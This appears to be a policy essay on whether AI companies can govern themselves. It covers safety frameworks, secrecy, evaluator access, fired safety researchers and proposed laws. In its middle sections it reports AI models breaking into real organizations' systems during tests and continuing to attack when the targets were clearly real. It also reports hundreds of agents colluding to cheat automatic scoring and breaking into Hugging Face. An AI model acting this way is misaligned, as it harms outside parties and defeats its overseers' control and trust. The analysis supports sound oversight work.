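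### Company safety frameworks

Gieryn's third purpose is protecting autonomy, and AI researchers first tried to do this by imitating the biologists. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, held a three-day meeting at Asilomar. Sundaram reports that it produced 23 principles on research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. The principles covered much more than the biologists had been willing to discuss in 1975, but they were far less specific. They included nothing like the biologists' rules on gloves and air locks, and no funder like the NIH was ready to enforce them.

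Companies later made more detailed promises in safety frameworks. Under these, a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and promises to add certain safeguards if it finds them. For example, if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company might have to protect the model better against theft and block certain answers before releasing it. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within a year. Anthropic loosely modeled its safety levels on those of biological laboratories, so its framework, like the Asilomar statement, matched the precautions to the risk.

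Such a framework protects a company's autonomy if it persuades legislators that they don't need to act. It can also serve as a draft of a law, as the Asilomar statement did for the NIH's rules. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. Competition could encourage careful work where customers can see the difference, but they can't easily see whether a company has tested for a rare disaster. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had a similar problem because its members graded themselves.

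In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits on how capable their models become. Each would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. One measure he suggested was pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the word that came next)

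perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten, its loss is about 2.3 and its perplexity is 10. A better model has lower figures. (Models actually predict pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.)

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on the company's behalf by publishing its loss figures over time. He welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The measure does not cover the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its model considerably more capable.

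The proposal would be a significant sacrifice if companies kept to it, and sharing the figures would let outsiders see some of what they are doing. But each company would apparently judge for itself whether it understood its models well enough to continue. That judgment would be harder for outsiders to check than a loss figure, which they could verify if they had access to the model and the test data. Companies would also have strong commercial reasons to decide quickly that they understood enough.

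### Facts that only the companies have

The strongest case for deferring to AI companies is that outsiders get important facts wrong. For example, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a December 2026 statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation the company used to train its Claude models. Most of those released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, he said, including some that advanced the state of the art.

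Regulators and researchers have used the amount of computation used to train a model as a sign of how dangerous it might be. A law that covers only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would not cover a very capable model that needed 5 × 10²⁵. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, which would cover that model. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thought the company trained its models more efficiently.

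Some outsiders saw at once that their plans might have to change. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points to proposals for international agreements that depend on monitoring large groups of computers. If developers can build powerful models with much less computation, dangerous work could go on in places that nobody monitors. Another user replied that Anthropic had described only most of its models, so the most powerful ones might have used more computation. Both users could reason about the figure without working at Anthropic because the company had published it.

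This knowledge differs from the skill that Polanyi described, such as a virologist's years of laboratory experience, which can't be passed on in a sentence. Anthropic corrected a widespread mistake with a single number. Outsiders had been wrong because AI companies keep such figures from their competitors, and so from everyone else. Their mistake therefore doesn't support Schmidt's claim that people outside the industry couldn't understand what was possible.

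The secrecy also keeps information from people within the industry. McCandlish said Anthropic could not know how much computation other developers used, so its own staff are outsiders on that question. Somebody who has worked in AI for 20 years may know less about a particular model than a new employee of the company that made it.

Companies also influence which facts reach the public. Transformer quotes a former OpenAI employee who described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checking research before publication, mostly for how it would look. A former researcher there is also quoted as saying that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Anonymous former employees may have grievances, and other companies may work differently. But if they are right, outsiders who rely on published research will underestimate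 the dangers, however competent they are.

Even if companies published more, outsiders would still lack some of what insiders know. People who spend months with a model may learn to notice odd behavior that they can't fully describe, and an outsider with only a report would miss it. That is a reason to let qualified outsiders work with the model, as Amodei proposes with his embedded evaluators. McCandlish accepted that disclosing Anthropic's figures would put it at some competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy. The same reasoning could apply to many other facts that companies still keep secret.

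### Deciding what to release

AI companies have begun to decide which secrets are too dangerous to publish. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to repair their programs before attackers had similar tools. It gave up some sales by restricting access, but it also chose who got the early protection.

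In July Anthropic published some of what the model had helped to find. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another that worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used method of its kind for encrypting data. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publication carried little immediate danger.

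Outside cryptographers could check these results. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because researchers can share the code and anyone can test whether it recovers the secret keys. A small improvement like the one on AES is harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof, but a human expert may still have to confirm that it proves the right thing.

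The companies handled their next discovery differently. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's newer encryption standards, which rely on different mathematics.

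Withholding the methods is easy to defend. If the companies published them now, attackers could use them before banks and hospitals had changed their systems. People can also follow the main advice, to switch to the newer standards, without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones. Both companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

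But independent cryptographers can't test these findings as they could those published in July, so the public has to take the reassurance on trust. The official warnings were also confusing. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on December 2 three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, found no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. These statements could both be true if the danger is serious but not yet urgent, though a hospital manager deciding what to replace first would want to know more. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the companies and the administration coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled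 markets.

The companies also defended their freedom to keep looking for such weaknesses. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The Academy panel of 1982 likewise thought the country would be safer if it stayed ahead of its rivals. But the panel also wanted scientists to be free to publish their findings, whereas the AI companies want to keep some of theirs secret.

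The AI companies may well be right to keep the methods secret, but that doesn't mean only they can understand the problem. Cryptographers elsewhere could probably judge the attacks if they saw them. The case for secrecy depends on how many systems remain exposed, and it will weaken as people switch to the new standards. The companies have given no date for publication, and for now only they and the officials they have briefed know enough to say when publishing would be safe.

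## How outsiders have answered the AI companies' claim

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models they were testing had broken into other organizations' computers. Both companies investigated themselves and agreed to let outsiders investigate too. Lawmakers, a state government and the European Commission have since tried to gain more say over how such companies work. The outsiders have learned a good deal about what happened, but they have had much less influence over which questions to ask, what the public may read and how much risk is acceptable.

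### What the companies found when they investigated themselves

Anthropic was running exercises in which its model Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. On July 30 Anthropic reported that a search of about 141,000 test records had found three cases in which Claude entered the systems of real organizations.

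Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures than to faults in Claude, because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. The company withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded tests and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had read the evidence with bias and pursued their task recklessly.

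Only someone with access to the models could have done those experiments, so the September account shows what insiders can contribute. It was also harsher than the July account, which would be surprising from a company that cared only about its reputation. But the milder explanation had stood for weeks, and the company admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

A fourth incident came to light only because Anthropic's staff were gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Preparing for METR's investigation had improved the company's own. METR is to investigate all four incidents but does not appear to have published its findings yet.

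OpenAI's case was larger. In July its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said early on that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page report, and according to Fortune (2026), the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day.

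Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and they worked together on ways to cheat the automatic scoring. Their main reason for the attack seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. If so, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the motive.

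### What the investigators needed from OpenAI

The three investigators depended on OpenAI for nearly all their evidence. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a broader set. They eventually spent six days at the company, spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning.

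They could check some of this. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. But they had to take OpenAI's word for other things. They could not run experiments on the model responsible for about 95 percent of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

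OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They excluded the question of whether the company's safeguards were adequate, which people outside OpenAI had the most reason to ask. They also excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The scope resembles the agenda at Asilomar, where the biologists discussed how to contain their experiments but not whether to do them.

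OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the published analysis, and it limited the investigators to 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and his colleagues took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing. They admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. Few investigators would be so candid, but an investigator who needs a company's permission for the next investigation is in a poor position to criticize that company.

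The investigators also couldn't read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing. OpenAI's own staff would have much the same problem with records on this scale, because they can't read millions of words a day either.

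### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. In May METR (2026) examined the company's argument about AI speeding up AI research and found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Lipsitch and Inglesby had similarly criticized Fouchier's calculation by showing that some of its inputs were weaker than they looked.

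By November METR and Anthropic agreed on more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold in Anthropic's own framework. The review is a real check on Anthropic because the company could no longer be the only judge of whether it had reached the threshold, although it had still chosen where to set it.

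The terms of these reviews have changed quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. Under a newer arrangement, described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team gets much the same access as employees. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators should see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

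This gives METR more knowledge but helps everyone else less. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most useful. Readers of the assessment mostly have to trust METR, whereas anyone could read Fouchier's article and ask where the factor of 10 came from.

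More evaluators would help if they reached their views independently. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked. Irene Solaiman, who runs policy at Hugging Face, pointed out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three who investigated the OpenAI incident, argues in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science isn't ready for ordinary audits, because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies also don't make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. AI evaluators have no equivalent of the accounting rules that accountants use to check a company's books.

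This is a problem for outside evaluators, but it is at least as bad for the companies' claim to judge for themselves, because if the methods don't exist, insiders don't have them either. Publishing the evidence would let more people work on the methods, which is Cotra's main reason for wanting it published.

### Who may talk to the evaluators

On October 9 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers gave different reasons, both of which appear in the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

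OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details of what they had disclosed.

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni's job involved working with other companies on OpenAI's promise to keep its models monitorable, and Balesni had removed anything sensitive before sharing material. The three also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

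Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still disclose something that the rules forbid. Outsiders can't tell without knowing what the researchers shared. A company also has good reasons to protect some information, such as security weaknesses it has not yet fixed.

However, the dispute matters whoever is right. METR's investigators had relied on conversations with OpenAI's staff to understand their data. Employees who think a badly judged answer could get them fired will probably say less, and an evaluator may never learn what they left out. Anthropic's agreement with METR about its own four incidents addresses this by permitting employees to share confidential information. Such permission is more useful if it is in writing before anyone needs it. Peter Buxtun complained about the Tuskegee study inside the government for years before he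 went to the press, and an insider who can safely speak to an evaluator has less need to go to the press.

### A government body with its own experts

Eric Schmidt said in 2023 that nobody in government could get AI regulation right. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is good evidence that governments can at least acquire the technical knowledge. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the institute reported that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for the newer model was $168. The institute's experiment was an outside test of OpenAI's decision to give both models its "Critical" rating for hacking ability, and the institute said the result supported that decision.

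The institute's work shows that people can have the relevant skill without working for the company that made the model. It doesn't show that ordinary officials can judge AI, because the institute presumably acquired this competence partly by hiring from the field. The institute also depends on the companies to supply models with the usual safeguards turned off, though it doesn't need their money.

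Outside testers make mistakes too. The institute's network at first gave the OpenAI models more access than intended. In August it disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The faulty setup behind Anthropic's own incidents belonged to Irregular, an outside evaluation company. If outsiders do more of the dangerous testing, they will need safety rules of their own.

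### Who would judge under the new arrangements

So far the companies have mostly chosen which outsiders to admit and on what terms. Several newer arrangements would change this to different degrees.

| Arrangement | Who judges | What they can do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Companies' safety teams and the auditors they hire | Nothing legally binding, because the commitments are voluntary | Signed September 29; teams and auditors due by December 31 |
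| FRONTIER Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Approve or refuse advanced models before release | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | A new regulator, evaluators inside the companies, and courts | Block models, limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers pay for some harms | Discussion draft |
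| California's lawsuit | A court | Decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate | Filed November 16 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine the makers | Powers in force since August 2; formal investigations expected |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the Trump administration's term for all AI, leaves the most to the companies. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a standard to apply.

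A company can usually replace an auditor it hires, whereas METR takes no payment for its assessments. Outside certification did not noticeably improve the chemical industry's record, which is discouraging. The accord could still be useful if the auditors find problems and somebody else has the power to punish companies for them.

The three proposals in Congress would give someone that power. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that all three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not give the regulator binding safety standards to apply. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That would put the burden of proof on the company, whereas a regulator that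 can only block models would have to find a reason to act.

However, approval before release would come too late for the incidents of 2026, which happened during testing. The SAFE AI Act suits them better because it would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties such as Hugging Face. It has one Republican backer, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and, like the other two proposals, it is not law.

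A lawsuit can proceed without Congress acting first. California alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of OpenAI's inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). A judge could examine that claim without mastering machine learning. As Eric Johnson suggested for particle colliders, the court could look at how the company had behaved, including what its staff knew and how they responded.

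Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on the company's August report, and OpenAI told METR's investigators that a model had first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on June 26. The court would still have to decide how a careful company would have interpreted such signs at the time. Liability also applies only after somebody has been harmed. That may be enough for a break-in, but no court could undo the kind of catastrophe that many safety researchers fear.

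### Where research ends and a product begins

The European Commission can already fine the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, by up to 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission had asked the companies how they test and contain their models. On December 6, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was studying their answers and could open formal investigations before the end of the month.

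Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover these tests, because it exempts research, testing and development on a model before the maker puts it on the market or into service. On this view, a company that tries out an unreleased model on a hacking exercise is doing research, and the Commission has to wait until there is a product. The exemption is sensible, because if every early experiment had to meet the rules for finished products, a university group could hardly build anything, and companies might test their models less.

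The incidents are hard to classify as either research or commercial work. About 95 percent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI said it never intended to sell. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company offers to the public. If Sol was already on sale when the tests took place, the exemption is harder to apply to it. Even the research model might have contributed to products, for example by producing training data, but METR's investigators had no mandate to look into this. Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that it regularly runs before releasing a model, partly to find out whether a product is ready.

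The Act's exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This provision seems aimed at deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and the companies did not mean to test their models on real targets, so a defender could argue that an accident is not a real-world test. The Commission could answer that the distinction is meant to protect people outside the laboratory, and that the agents reached them.

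Under either reading, whether the work is called "research" would determine who may judge it, much as the labels "science" and "policy" did in the disputes over chemicals that Jasanoff studied. President Reagan's 1985 directive drew a similar line based on whether scientists ordinarily publish the results. By that definition, a secret test of a commercial model would have little claim to protection as research.

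### How AI differs from biology

AI insiders are much more openly divided than the gene-splicing biologists were, and some, such as Amodei and Lifland, ask for government limits. This makes outside control more likely, because legislators who want to act can find experts to support and advise them, though they still have to decide which experts to believe. An insider who asks for regulation may also have a large influence over what the rules cover, and a leading company could prefer rules that its rivals would find harder to meet.

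The companies' secrecy protects self-governance in practice, because an evaluator who needs permission to see the evidence can't act without the company's cooperation. Critics of the influenza experiments, by contrast, could work from published papers and accident records, and those who doubted Fouchier's estimate didn't need to enter his laboratory. But secrecy also weakens the argument for self-governance, because outsiders could learn a great deal from a company's test records if a law required the company to hand them over.

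No funder has the kind of power over the leading AI companies that the NIH has over the researchers it funds. Nobody can therefore enforce a promise among the companies, and each has a reason to break it if it expects the others to. This is a reason to favor legislation.

Control over access to a large market may be the closest equivalent to the NIH's power. The European Commission can keep a model from being sold to some 450 million people, which even a rich company would take seriously. But if the research exemption covers everything that happens before a model goes on sale, this power would not apply to the stage when most of the 2026 incidents occurred.
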